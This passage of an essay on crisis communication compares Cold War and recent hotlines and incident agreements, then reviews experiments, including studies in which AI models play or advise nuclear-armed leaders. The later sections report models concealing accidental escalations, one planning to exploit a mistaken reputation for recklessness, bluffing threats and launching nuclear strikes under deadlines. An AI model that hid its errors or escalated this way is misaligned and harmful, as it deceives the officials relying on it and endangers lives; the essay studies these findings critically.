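Watt (2023), in *Hotline Is Adopted Between the United States and the Soviet Union*, links the hotline that the two governments set up in June 1963 to the slow messages between them during the Cuban missile crisis. The line carried only text. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), available in a copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), required each government to keep its end working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. It did not require either government to send a message or answer one. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward".

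In a December 1962 paper quoted in FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*, the United States considered it neither necessary nor desirable to list in advance every situation in which leaders might use the hotline. Leaving its uses open worked well enough in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, the US Navy launched aircraft towards it, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why. The two governments used it again during the war of October 1973.

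The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents did what the hotline memorandum had avoided and said when a government must speak. The text in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* requires each side to notify the other "immediately" of three kinds of event, if they could create a risk of nuclear war:

- an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon
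- unidentified objects on missile warning systems
- signs of interference with those systems or their communications.

The owner of the weapon must also try at once to make it harmless or destroy it. Each side must notify the other of planned missile launches that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. In any other unexplained nuclear incident, each side must act in a way that the other is less likely to misread. The two sides use the hotline for urgent messages.

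These are the kind of triggers and holding actions an exit plan needs, but the record of their use is poor. In November 1979 somebody loaded a training program into American warning computers, which showed a massive Soviet attack. American officials seem not to have notified Moscow. Within a week, after the press reported the alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained about it in a private message to President Carter. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system was faulty, and his government did not tell Washington. The public learned of the incident only in the 1990s.

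Officials in both countries could have argued that a false alarm creates no risk of war once somebody has recognised it as false. The trigger is weak because the side that judges the risk is the one that would have to admit its warning system had failed, so it has an obvious reason to decide that no notice is due. A threshold of "threatens national security", the phrase Bessent used for the US–China AI channel, would have the same weakness.

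### What the 1972 agreement asks of a captain

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped each other, and aircraft of both sides flew mock attacks. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972, as FAS summarises it, required commanders to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations, keep a safe distance while spying, and use recognised signals when manoeuvring nearby. They could not simulate attacks or shine searchlights on the other ship's bridge. Governments had to warn of dangerous exercises, normally three to five days ahead, and pass information about incidents through the naval attachés in each capital. The two navies would meet every year to review what had happened. The agreement did not limit where either navy could go or what it could carry.

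Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft. The US Navy refused, and the Soviets gave way on the understanding that the question could come up again, but it has never been settled. Moss, a specialist at the US Naval War College writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, thinks the time for fixed distances may have come, because radar and satellite navigation make them easy to measure and because, when an attack aircraft makes a fast, low pass over a ship, the captain has to guess what the pilot intends. A fixed distance would be a much better trigger than "caution and prudence". Pilots would also know exactly how close they could fly without breaking the rule.

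Most people who have studied the agreement think it reduced incidents, but the evidence is weaker than the agreement's reputation suggests. In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that the frequency of incidents was "way down from what it was in the 1960s ...". Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, writes that incidents fell substantially in the first decade, but gives no annual counts. A review of Winkler's later book by the Naval Historical Foundation (2018) mentions more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies. That is about seven a year, but without a figure for the 1960s it doesn't show whether incidents fell. Incidents might also have fallen without the agreement, since relations improved in the early 1970s and American ships left the waters around Vietnam.

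Better evidence comes from specific practices that changed after a complaint, though it rests on the recollections of people who ran the system. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for wreckage. The US Navy protested using the procedure in the agreement. The Pacific Fleet commander, Admiral Foley, recalled telling the Soviets to cut it out if the agreement meant anything, "and they did". In *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022), Lehman describes Soviet complaints about how American fighters joined up with Soviet bombers, and says the Americans changed their procedures.

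The annual meeting seems to have mattered more than the rules. In 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans counted eight violations of the agreement around a single ship, the *Harlan County*. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's meeting, due in Moscow in May. According to Winkler, a Defense Department lawyer objected that the Soviets could call postponement a breach, and that the meeting was the place to complain about violations. The delegation went to Moscow, declined the extravagant social programme outside the city, and raised the *Harlan County* violations.

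*Cold War at sea*, Winkler's dissertation, concludes that these navy-to-navy channels changed the two navies' behaviour more than ordinary diplomacy did. One reason was that the Soviet Navy had its own stake in them. Captain Melanson, an American delegate, thought Soviet admirals valued the agreement because dealing directly with the US Navy set their service apart from the other Soviet services.

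The agreement was little help when a government wanted a collision. In February 1988, two Soviet warships rammed two American warships that were sailing through Soviet-claimed waters in the Black Sea to assert a right of passage. The two governments dealt with this by separately negotiating a shared interpretation of the law on passage.

The regular meetings have also been interrupted. Moss notes gaps of several years between reviews, and a 2014 American law restricting military cooperation with Russia. In 2016 and 2017, Russian aircraft repeatedly flew low and close past American destroyers. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) records a meeting in May 2021, after a year without one because of the pandemic. Russia invaded Ukraine nine months later. Yet when a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea in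 March 2023 and brought it down, the two defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day.

### Crossed borders and jammed networks

The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities is the closest of the Cold War texts to an exit plan. It covers four things that one side's forces might do near the other's in peacetime: enter its territory by accident or because they had no choice, use a harmful laser, hamper its forces in an agreed "special caution area", and interfere with its command networks. The text, published by the United Nations as *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990), gives officers steps to follow. A pilot who realises he is about to cross the border must keep trying to reach the other side by radio, on frequencies listed in an annex. Officers on the ground must give him instructions and what help they can. He must then leave or land where they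 tell him. If he lands, they must protect his aircraft, help repair it and let him contact his attaché as soon as possible.

The clause on lasers follows the same pattern. Officers who think a laser is illuminating them must immediately try to contact the officers on the other side, who must investigate and turn off their laser if it could do harm.

The clause on command networks resembles a rule for AI agents, but it is weak. An officer who detects interference "may" tell the other side, which must stop it only if it establishes that its own forces are the cause. Nobody else may check that finding. The agreement also applies only to armed forces operating near each other, so it would not cover an agent run by a company on another continent. HCSS's *The Pro and Contra of an Incidents at Sea Agreement for Cyberspace* (2021) considers a cyber version of the 1972 agreement, and notes that tensions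 kept rising after Presidents Obama and Xi agreed to stop stealing commercial secrets online.

When American and Soviet officials signed the 1989 pact, they said it covered only unintentional acts by their armed forces, not cases like KAL 007, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd*. The Soviet Union collapsed two years after the pact took effect, so it never faced a serious test between the two countries. Other countries copied both the pact and the earlier incidents-at-sea agreement. The European Leadership Network counts 12 incidents-at-sea agreements and 4 dangerous-activities agreements between individual NATO members and Russia, but doubts their practical effect because they leave out many kinds of encounter.

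### Hainan, April 2001

The United States and China signed a maritime agreement in January 1998. Its full name, as FAS gives it, describes a "consultation mechanism to strengthen military maritime safety". It mostly provided for officers to meet and discuss safety, and it did not specify who should call whom after a collision.

On the morning of 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane south-east of Hainan island. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The American crew of 24 sent distress calls, got no answer, and made an emergency landing at a Chinese air base without permission. The previous December, American officials had protested about close intercepts.

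The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers personally. He and his staff kept telephoning the foreign and defence ministries, but for most of the day nobody would talk to them. An assistant foreign minister received him that evening, about twelve hours after the collision. American diplomats first saw the crew late on 3 April. By then each government had publicly blamed the other, and President Bush had demanded the return of the crew and the plane. A hotline between the two presidents had existed since 1998, but the two governments handled the dispute through the ambassador and the foreign ministry.

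China released the crew on 12 April, after Prueher signed a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without verbal clearance. Chinese officials could present the letter as an apology, while American officials could deny having admitted fault. China returned the aircraft in pieces in July. The two militaries did not hold a special meeting under the 1998 agreement until September.

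The 1989 Soviet agreement had described almost exactly what the Americans wanted at Hainan, including the crew's access to an attaché and the protection of the aircraft. It is unclear whether Soviet officers would have left a spy plane full of secret equipment alone. China's leaders had good reasons to wait, because they needed time to hear from Hainan and agree among themselves on an account, and their engineers had an American intelligence aircraft to examine.

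Later proposals disagree about whether a stronger written agreement would have helped. Jones (2019), an American naval officer, wants the United States and China to sign the 1998 agreement again at executive level, on the model of the 1972 US-Soviet agreement. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues that this model would not work between the United States and China. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted free movement at sea, but China reads the law of the sea very differently, and most of the harassment comes from fishing boats and law-enforcement ships that a navy-to-navy agreement would not bind.

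Crisis calls between the American and Chinese militaries still go unanswered. China suspended several defence contacts in August 2022, and in February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023) describes a long pattern in which Beijing withholds military contact to show displeasure and then offers it back as a concession. Kardon, who wrote the military part, calls it "a heroic assumption" that the Chinese military would pick up in a crisis. China could also suspend an AI incident channel when relations worsen, which is when the two governments would most need it.

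### A missile nobody meant to fire

On the evening of 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a cruise missile during maintenance. The missile, which carried no warhead, flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, damaging property but killing nobody.

India and Pakistan already had a channel well suited to reporting the accident. A telephone line has connected their armies' directors general of military operations since 1971, and the directors' staffs normally speak every week. There is no sign that anyone in India used the line to report the launch. Pakistan's military spokesman announced the intrusion on the evening of 10 March, and India admitted the accident the next evening, two days after it happened. Pakistan's foreign ministry asked why India had not informed it immediately and proposed a joint investigation. India instead held its own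 inquiry and dismissed three air force officers in August.

The written agreements also had a gap. A 2005 agreement required advance notice of ballistic missile tests, and a 2007 agreement covered accidents with nuclear weapons, but neither covered an unarmed cruise missile launched by mistake. Still, nothing in them prevented India from telephoning Pakistan, and Indian officers would have known within minutes that a missile had been launched and roughly where it was heading.

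Pakistan did not retaliate, although Bloomberg reported that its forces had prepared a missile to fire back. This restraint owed a lot to luck, because the Indian missile hit no one and came in a quiet month. In May 2025, when India reportedly fired the same type of missile at Pakistani air bases, Pakistan would not have waited two days to hear that India had launched one by mistake.

### Strikes with a warning

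Governments have also used communication channels to limit deliberate attacks. On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, the general who ran Iran's operations abroad. Within hours, according to press accounts, the United States used the Swiss embassy in Tehran to ask Iran not to escalate. The embassy has represented American interests in Iran since 1980.

Early on 8 January Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. The Iraqi prime minister's office said Iran had told it shortly after midnight that the response had begun or was about to begin, and would hit only places where American forces were. The troops had already dispersed or taken shelter, largely because of American intelligence warnings, so it is unclear how much Iran's notice helped. Nobody died, but more than 100 soldiers suffered brain injuries. Iran's foreign minister announced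 that the response was "concluded", and Trump said Iran appeared to be standing down.

Although the two governments had managed their exit well, an Iranian air defence crew near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner shortly after take-off, a few hours after Iran fired its missiles, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's investigation found that the crew had not realigned its radar after moving, so the airliner seemed to come from the wrong direction. The operator could not reach his superiors and fired without approval. Iranian officials had left civil airspace open while their air defences waited for an American counter-attack, and they denied responsibility for the crash for three days.

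The messages between capitals had dealt with the opponent but left out a missile crew on high alert and the airlines flying past it. An exit plan for an AI crisis could have the same gap if two governments agreed to stop while automated defences on either side kept treating every unusual connection as an attack. The holding action therefore has to reach the people and systems that can still attack.

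Iran and the United States exchanged strikes in June 2025 but also signalled restraint. American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June, and Washington reportedly told Tehran that it planned no more strikes. The next day Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. Iranian officials said the number matched the bombs the Americans had dropped. Iran had given notice hours earlier through diplomatic channels, and Qatar closed its airspace before the missiles came. Defenders shot down all but one, and nobody was hurt. Trump publicly thanked Iran for the warning and later that day announced a ceasefire between Iran and Israel, which Qatar had helped arrange.

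No treaty required either warning. Both worked because Iran's leaders wanted to be seen to retaliate without starting a larger war, and American leaders were willing to let them. The second de-escalation lasted eight months, until the war of 2026.

### The call of 10 May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and struck targets there on 7 May, and the two countries attacked each other with drones, missiles and artillery for four days.

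India's director general of military operations, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, said afterwards that when the strikes began he had tried to reach his Pakistani counterpart to explain their purpose. The Pakistani side brusquely refused and told him to expect a severe response. On 10 May the Pakistani general, Kashif Abdullah, called him at 15:35 Indian time, and they agreed that both sides would stop all firing and military action on land, in the air and at sea from 17:00. There were violations that night, but the two generals spoke again on 12 May and the ceasefire held.

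The United States claimed credit for the ceasefire. The secretary of state and the vice president had been calling leaders on both sides, Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did, and Pakistan thanked him. India insists that the two militaries agreed to it directly. American pressure may well explain why the Pakistani general called when he did, but the hotline explains how two armies fighting along hundreds of kilometres could agree on the same scope and hour, and stop 85 minutes later.

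### When people pick up the phone

| Event | First contact | Practice beforehand | Who gained from silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet harassment, 1983 | US Navy protest during the search | Yearly reviews since 1973 | Nobody for long |
| EP-3 collision, 2001 | China received the ambassador after about 12 hours | Safety consultations since 1998 | China |
| Stray missile, 2022 | India's public statement after two days | Weekly military calls | India |
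| Al Udeid, 2025 | Iran's warning, hours before | A similar warning in 2020 | Nobody |
| India–Pakistan, 10 May 2025 | Pakistan's call at 15:35 | Weekly military calls | Nobody by then |

Five cases are too few to prove much, and all five are famous. A call that clears up a mistake may never be reported, so channels probably work more often than the record shows.

Regular practice clearly helps, but it does not guarantee success. India and Pakistan had the same weekly calls in 2022 and 2025, with different results. Better relations do not explain the difference, because the two countries were bombing each other in 2025.

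A crisis contact needs authority over the activity that has to stop, which seniority alone does not guarantee. Prueher was senior and well known in Beijing, but the officers he knew there could not speak until their political leaders had decided what to say. The Soviet admirals who met the Americans each year were not especially powerful, yet they could order their own captains to stop shining searchlights. General Abdullah could commit his army to a ceasefire once his government had chosen one. For an AI agent, the contact would need to be an official who can order a company to cut the agent's access the same night. An ambassador or a safety researcher would first have to find such an official.

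The clearest difference between the cases seems to be whether a government gained by staying silent. In 1979, 1983, 2001 and 2022, the government that stayed silent was protecting a secret, hiding a failure or buying time. Before its attack on Al Udeid, Iran stood to lose by staying silent, because American deaths would have led the United States to bomb it again.

A simple calculation shows how an agreement might change this. Suppose that admitting an accident does a government 10 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, and that being caught concealing it does 30 in total, including embarrassment, suspicion and retaliation. The government gains by reporting only if the chance of being caught is above 10/30, or one third. A missile leaves a crater, so that chance is close to 1, but an AI agent that reads some files and leaves may never be noticed. Now suppose the two sides have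 agreed that the 48-hour hold on retaliation, from the invented hospital case, applies only if the responsible government reports before the other side asks. That might raise the total harm of being caught from 30 to 60, and the government would then gain by reporting if the chance of being caught were above one sixth.

An attacker could also report promptly and call the attack an accident, so the hold should also depend on the reporting side handing over its logs. India's two-day delay in reporting its missile in 2022 is a problem for the calculation, because its officials must have known that Pakistan would find the missile. They wanted time. The remedy is a deadline set in hours and a first message short enough for an official to send before anyone has worked out whom to blame.

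## Whether people and AI models follow written steps under time pressure

Historical crises cannot show how much a written procedure helps, because nobody can rerun them without it. Experimenters can make that comparison on a small scale. They have tested whether people follow written steps in an emergency and have begun to test how AI models behave when they play or advise a national leader. No experiment seems to have put two rivals, human or AI, through the same crisis with and without an agreed exit plan, so the evidence below is indirect.

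### Crisis checklists in simulated operating rooms

Arriaga, Bader and colleagues ran the best-known test with people, *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (2013). Seventeen operating-room teams from three hospitals dealt with 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest, a severe allergic reaction and heavy bleeding. Each team had written checklists for half of its emergencies and worked from memory in the rest. The teams missed 23 percent of the steps that doctors regard as lifesaving when they worked from memory, but only 6 percent when they had the checklists. Every team did better with the checklists.

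The design is strong because each team served as its own comparison, and the researchers adjusted for learning and tiredness during the session. However, they measured whether teams followed the list, which is easier to improve than whether real patients survive.

The difference between missing 23 percent of steps and missing 6 percent matters even more when every step is necessary. Suppose an exit plan works only if officials carry out seven steps, and they miss each step independently at the rates in the trial. They would complete all seven 16 percent of the time from memory and 65 percent with a list. Both figures are probably too low, because missed steps tend to be concentrated in confused teams.

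People who have a checklist may not follow it. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared deaths at 101 hospitals in Ontario before and after the hospitals adopted a routine surgical safety checklist. Hospitals reported using it in almost every operation, yet the death rate only fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a difference that could have been due to chance. One plausible explanation is that some staff ticked the boxes without doing the steps. That checklist was for ordinary operations, but officials could treat an exit plan the same way if their ministry wrote it only because a law required one.

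### If-then plans

Psychologists have studied a simpler kind of written step, the if-then plan, which links a cue to an action, such as "If it is five o'clock on Monday, I will walk home." Someone who has made such a plan should react to the cue without having to decide again, which is also the purpose of a trigger in an exit plan.

Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests of if-then plans in 2006 and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations, which means the average person with a plan does better than about 74 percent of people without one. *The When and How of Planning*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, covered 642 tests and found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on what the researchers measured. At 0.27, the average person with a plan does better than about 61 percent of people without one.

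In the 2024 analysis, plans worked better when they had a strict if-then form, when people had rehearsed them, and when people strongly wanted the result. The first two conditions are easy to meet. Officials can write "If one of our agents is active on a foreign system without permission, call the duty officer" instead of "respond appropriately to serious incidents," and they can rehearse the call. The third is harder to meet, because an official who would rather hide an accident does not want the plan's intended result. This research gives little reason to think that an if-then plan would change his mind.

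Most tests of if-then plans concern individuals with goals such as exercising more. Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer (2015) tested small groups that had to decide how much more to invest in a failing project, which is closer to the decisions a cabinet faces. Groups with an if-then plan to judge the project as neutral observers were less inclined to keep investing than groups that only had the goal of judging it that way. Governments that keep fighting a war because they have already lost so much could use such a plan, although the groups in the experiment had no enemy.

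### How far one room resembles two governments

Two governments in a dispute want different things, whereas everyone on a surgical team wants the patient to live and nobody gains if a nurse skips a step. Doctors also know from long experience which steps work, but no one has that experience with stopping an AI crisis.

Some parts of an exit plan still resemble work in an operating room, because a single organisation carries them out with one aim. In the invented hospital case, the engineer who notices the stray agent has to report it within the hour, cut its network access and keep the machines intact. With managers and lawyers calling her, she could easily forget the machines. A one-page list might well help her as much as it helped the surgical teams. The same goes for a duty officer who has to find the right number and give the right code at three in the morning.

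A checklist helps with lapses of memory and attention, but it cannot tell anyone whether to trust an opponent. Indian officers in March 2022 knew they had just launched a missile into Pakistan and did not need a list to remind them. State B's ministers would likewise remember the step requiring 48 hours without retaliation, but they would wonder whether it was still wise, since the other side might use the time to prepare another attack.

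### Limited nuclear options and Proud Prophet

American planners have tried to write restraint towards an opponent into their war plans. In January 1974 President Nixon ordered planners, in National Security Decision Memorandum 242, to prepare strikes much smaller than the huge attack in the 1961 war plan. If war came, the main aim would be "early war termination" on acceptable terms and at the lowest feasible level of conflict.

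A limited strike was meant to send enemy leaders a message. The United States would hit a few targets, spare others that the enemy valued more, and then pause so that the leaders could reconsider. They would have a reason to stop because the United States could still destroy the spared targets.

It proved hard to choose how large a strike should be to send the message. In *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), the journalist Fred Kaplan reports that when Henry Kissinger asked for a limited option in case the Soviet Union invaded Iran, the military first proposed nearly 200 nuclear weapons, which Kissinger thought absurdly many for a limited strike. A few weeks later it proposed a nuclear mine and two other weapons to block the roads, but he thought such a small attack would make the president look timid. A more basic problem was that the directive was an internal plan, and Soviet leaders had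 never agreed to treat a small nuclear strike as an invitation to stop. In public they rejected the idea that a nuclear war could stay limited.

In June 1983 the Pentagon tested its war plans in a secret game called Proud Prophet. Most of what the public knows about it comes from Paul Bracken, a participant who described it in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). He writes that the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the country's top military officer, General John Vessey, secretly took part. When the American side launched limited nuclear strikes, the Soviet side took them as an attack on its country and honour rather than as restraint, and replied with a massive attack on the United States. By Bracken's account, half a billion people died in the exchanges, and at least as many would have died later from radiation and hunger.

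This is a vivid warning but weak evidence, because it was a single game and Americans played the Soviet leaders. The Pentagon has released a report on it with large parts blacked out, so outsiders cannot tell who decided what, or whether a different opening would have changed the outcome. People also do not always escalate in such games. The political scientist Reid Pauly (2018) studied declassified reports of Pentagon games from 1958 to 1972 and found that the officials and experts who played were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

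### Three AI models in a nuclear crisis

With AI models, researchers can run many games and read each player's reasoning. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play games as the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. One state had the better nuclear arsenal, while the other had the larger army and a leader known for taking risks.

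Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time and chose from 30 actions, described only in words, that ranged from complete surrender through diplomatic protests and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities.

Each action had a hidden number: −95 for complete surrender, 0 for returning all forces to their positions before the crisis, 450 for a limited nuclear strike, and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. The side with the higher number generally gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two numbers. A lead of five points won the game.

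At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight actions, out of 30, that were numbered below zero. These included symbolic gestures of restraint and a ceasefire proposal, so a model could have tried one without giving up much. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their earlier positions, which happened 45 times, or in about 7 percent of choices.

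Payne concludes that the models sometimes reduced the violence but never chose accommodation or withdrawal. That seems slightly too strong, because most diplomats would call a return to earlier positions a withdrawal. The scale put such a return at zero, but the models could not see that. Still, it is remarkable that no losing model proposed a ceasefire.

Threats did not work well either. The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and opponents backed down on the next turn after 27 percent of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to carry them out, so its opponents began to ignore them.

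### Accidents that no model admitted

When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the simulation would replace it with one up to three steps more aggressive. Even announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons counted as nuclear level. Only the affected model learned that the escalation was an accident. Its opponent saw what looked like a deliberate act, much as Soviet officers did when an American U-2 strayed into their airspace in 1962. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games.

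After an accident, the prompt encouraged the model to consider telling its opponent in its next public statement, but Payne found that no model ever did. Some planned to take advantage of the mistake instead. Gemini reasoned after one accident that its opponent now thought it more reckless than it was, and that it could use this reputation to secure its gains. Opponents tended to attribute accidents to the other leader's character. After an accident by Claude, GPT-5.2 noted the other side's "consistent escalation bias" and did not consider that the escalation might have been accidental.

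Silence may have been sensible in this game because the opponent could not check whether an escalation was really an accident. Researchers could test whether proof makes a difference by adding one option to Payne's game, a report of an accident that the simulation confirms. They could then see whether the models use it and whether the games end with less violence.

Until someone runs that test, a government that uses a model to draft its crisis messages would be wise to make a named official responsible for reporting accidents, since none of these three models disclosed one even though they all had the chance to consider the advantages of honesty.

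### What a deadline does

Nine of Payne's games had no announced deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had announced deadlines of 12, 15 or 20 turns, and the model that held more territory at the deadline won. The table's wins and losses exclude games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Won–lost, no deadline | Won–lost, deadline | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline |
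|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 183 | 180 |

Deadlines changed every model's results, but sharply changed only GPT-5.2's behaviour. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. In a contest over mineral rights that ended on turn 15, it was behind on the last turn and wrote that there was "no future turn to recover". It launched a limited nuclear strike and won. It twice reached all-out nuclear war, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. Claude was about as aggressive with a deadline as without one, but lost more often because it mistook GPT-5.2's earlier restraint for weakness.

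Exit plans contain many deadlines, which might have the same effect. Suppose a state is behind in a dispute worth 100. If it gambles on a sudden attack, it will win everything with probability 0.3 and otherwise lose a further 30, so the gamble has an expected value of 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 30 = 9. If talks can continue and their likely result is worth 20, the state will wait. If a deadline is about to make its losses permanent, waiting is worth nothing and the gamble looks better.

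The danger of a deadline depends on what happens when it expires. A rule that a company must report an incident within an hour gives nobody a reason to attack just before the hour ends. A 48-hour ban on retaliation is riskier, because if both sides expect strikes at hour 48, each has a reason to strike at hour 47. The plan could reduce this risk by extending the ban automatically unless one side gives a day's notice, and by declaring that ground or access gained during the ban will not count in the settlement. By contrast, the American-Iranian memorandum of June 2026 allowed talks to continue past 60 days only if both sides agreed.

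Deadlines also help people reach agreements. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) found that when pairs of people bargained over money under a deadline, many of the deals came in the last few seconds. An exit plan without deadlines might let an incident drag on. But the worst those bargainers could do was fail to agree, and they had no weapons to use in the final minute.

### Objections to the game

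The most serious objection to Payne's study is that the models were playing to win a game in which aggression gained territory. The rules offered no settlement that both sides could count as a success. The scenarios also discouraged concessions. In one, the models were told that backing down would make allies defect, and in another that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". Human players might also have refused to make concessions under these rules, but the study included none for comparison.

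The scoring explains the general aggression better than it explains the complete absence of concessions. A symbolic gesture of restraint was numbered −5, so it would have lost a model hardly more territory than returning to earlier positions, which models chose 45 times. The wording of the scenarios may have mattered more, or the models may have learned in training that leaders should not look weak.

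The effect of the deadlines is also hard to separate from the effect of the scenarios. The games without deadlines were about alliances and rising powers, while several games with deadlines involved a threat to the state's survival. Payne acknowledges this, and also mentions that GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in early rounds of the first-strike scenario in which the deadline was not enforced. That would be good evidence that the deadline itself mattered, but his list of open-ended games includes none in that scenario.

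The number of games was also small. If deadlines made no difference to GPT-5.2's chances of winning, a split as lopsided as 0 wins in 4 games and 6 in 8 would still occur about 6 percent of the time. Its move towards nuclear weapons, from one of six appearances to all eight, is much harder to attribute to chance. Developers have since released newer versions of all three models, which may behave differently.

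### The same model in other experiments

A large benchmark published in August 2026 had more reassuring results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios as multiple-choice questions, varying the countries and wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose "no escalation" in 32 to 58 percent of answers, depending on the model. They chose to threaten the use of nuclear weapons in 8 to 22 percent and to use them in less than 2 percent.

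Part of the difference arises because a model has many chances to use a nuclear weapon in a game, but only one in a single question. A model that used one on 2 percent of turns would do so at least once in about 28 percent of 16-turn games. This effect falls far short of explaining the results for GPT-5.2, which took part in both studies. It almost never chose nuclear use in the benchmark, but used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its appearances in Payne's tournament.

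A third study, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), asked nine models, including GPT-5.2, for one decision at the end of a scripted dispute. Each model advised the only country with nuclear weapons, whose leaders expected the model to win, and a launch guaranteed victory without retaliation. Unlike in the other two studies, GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 percent of runs, even when its country was already certain to win. Its behaviour seems to depend heavily on whether it has been told to win and what a nuclear strike would achieve.

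Alarming language alone seems to matter less. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some prompts saying that the country's survival was at stake and that some officials favoured a strategic nuclear strike. This raised the share of nuclear threats and strikes for three of the eight models, by 4 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 8 for the most affected model. This is some evidence that GPT-5.2's much larger change in Payne's games came from the deadline or the scoring, not just the frightening scenarios.

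When Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question in the benchmark five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of prompts. For 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who consults a model once in a crisis may get something close to a random draw, so an exit plan that allows AI advice should require several runs and show officials how much the answers vary.

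The benchmark had no human answers for comparison, and its answer options did not include negotiating conditions, consulting allies or asking for more information. An exit plan would mostly tell an official to do these things. When the researchers offered "none of the above" in a small follow-up, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and often proposed diplomacy backed by pressure.

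Touchent mainly studied the effect of language. When the strike was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs with an English prompt and in none with the same prompt in Japanese. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to write out all reasoning in English raised the launch rate to 93 percent, while adding one to reason in Japanese left it at 37 percent. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language.

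A sentence about how to reason more than doubled the launch rate, though no official would think of adding it as a change of policy. Two governments could also give the same model the same facts in different languages and get opposite recommendations. This does not mean that governments should ask for advice in Japanese. Neither study tested prompts in Chinese, which is an obvious gap for a plan between Washington and Beijing.

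### A written instruction to consider de-escalation

The closest thing to a test of a written exit step on AI models is an older experiment with a small model. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had copies of a Mistral model play eight countries for 14 simulated days. They adapted the game from a 2024 study in which every model tended to escalate. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, and the researchers scored how aggressive the choices were.

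Without help, the average score was 6.37. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation, including the point that adversaries may misread its actions, reduced the score by 8 percent. Instructing it to write down private thoughts about de-escalation strategies before choosing reduced the score by 57 percent, to 2.76, and the countries stopped using nuclear weapons altogether. Tensions still rose over the 14 days, but much less. This fits the research on people fairly well, because a specific step at a specific moment helped far more than general knowledge.

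The exact figures mean little because the experiment used a single weak model and ran each version only ten times. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the restrained countries achieved their aims. All eight countries received the same instruction, so the experiment cannot show how a country with the instruction fares against one without it. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained without being told to be, and it lost every time to opponents that were not restrained. Before telling its own model to look for ways to de-escalate, a government would want to know whether the other side has done the same.

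## Stopping rules that act automatically

Unlike written instructions, an automatic stop doesn't depend on a person or AI model to carry it out in the middle of a crisis, and the main argument for it is speed. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by an army officer and two academics who used to work in finance, argues for building the stop into military AI systems because they may react to one another faster than any commander can follow. It adds that having a human approve every step may then only delay the escalation, because someone with minutes to decide will tend to accept whatever the system recommends.

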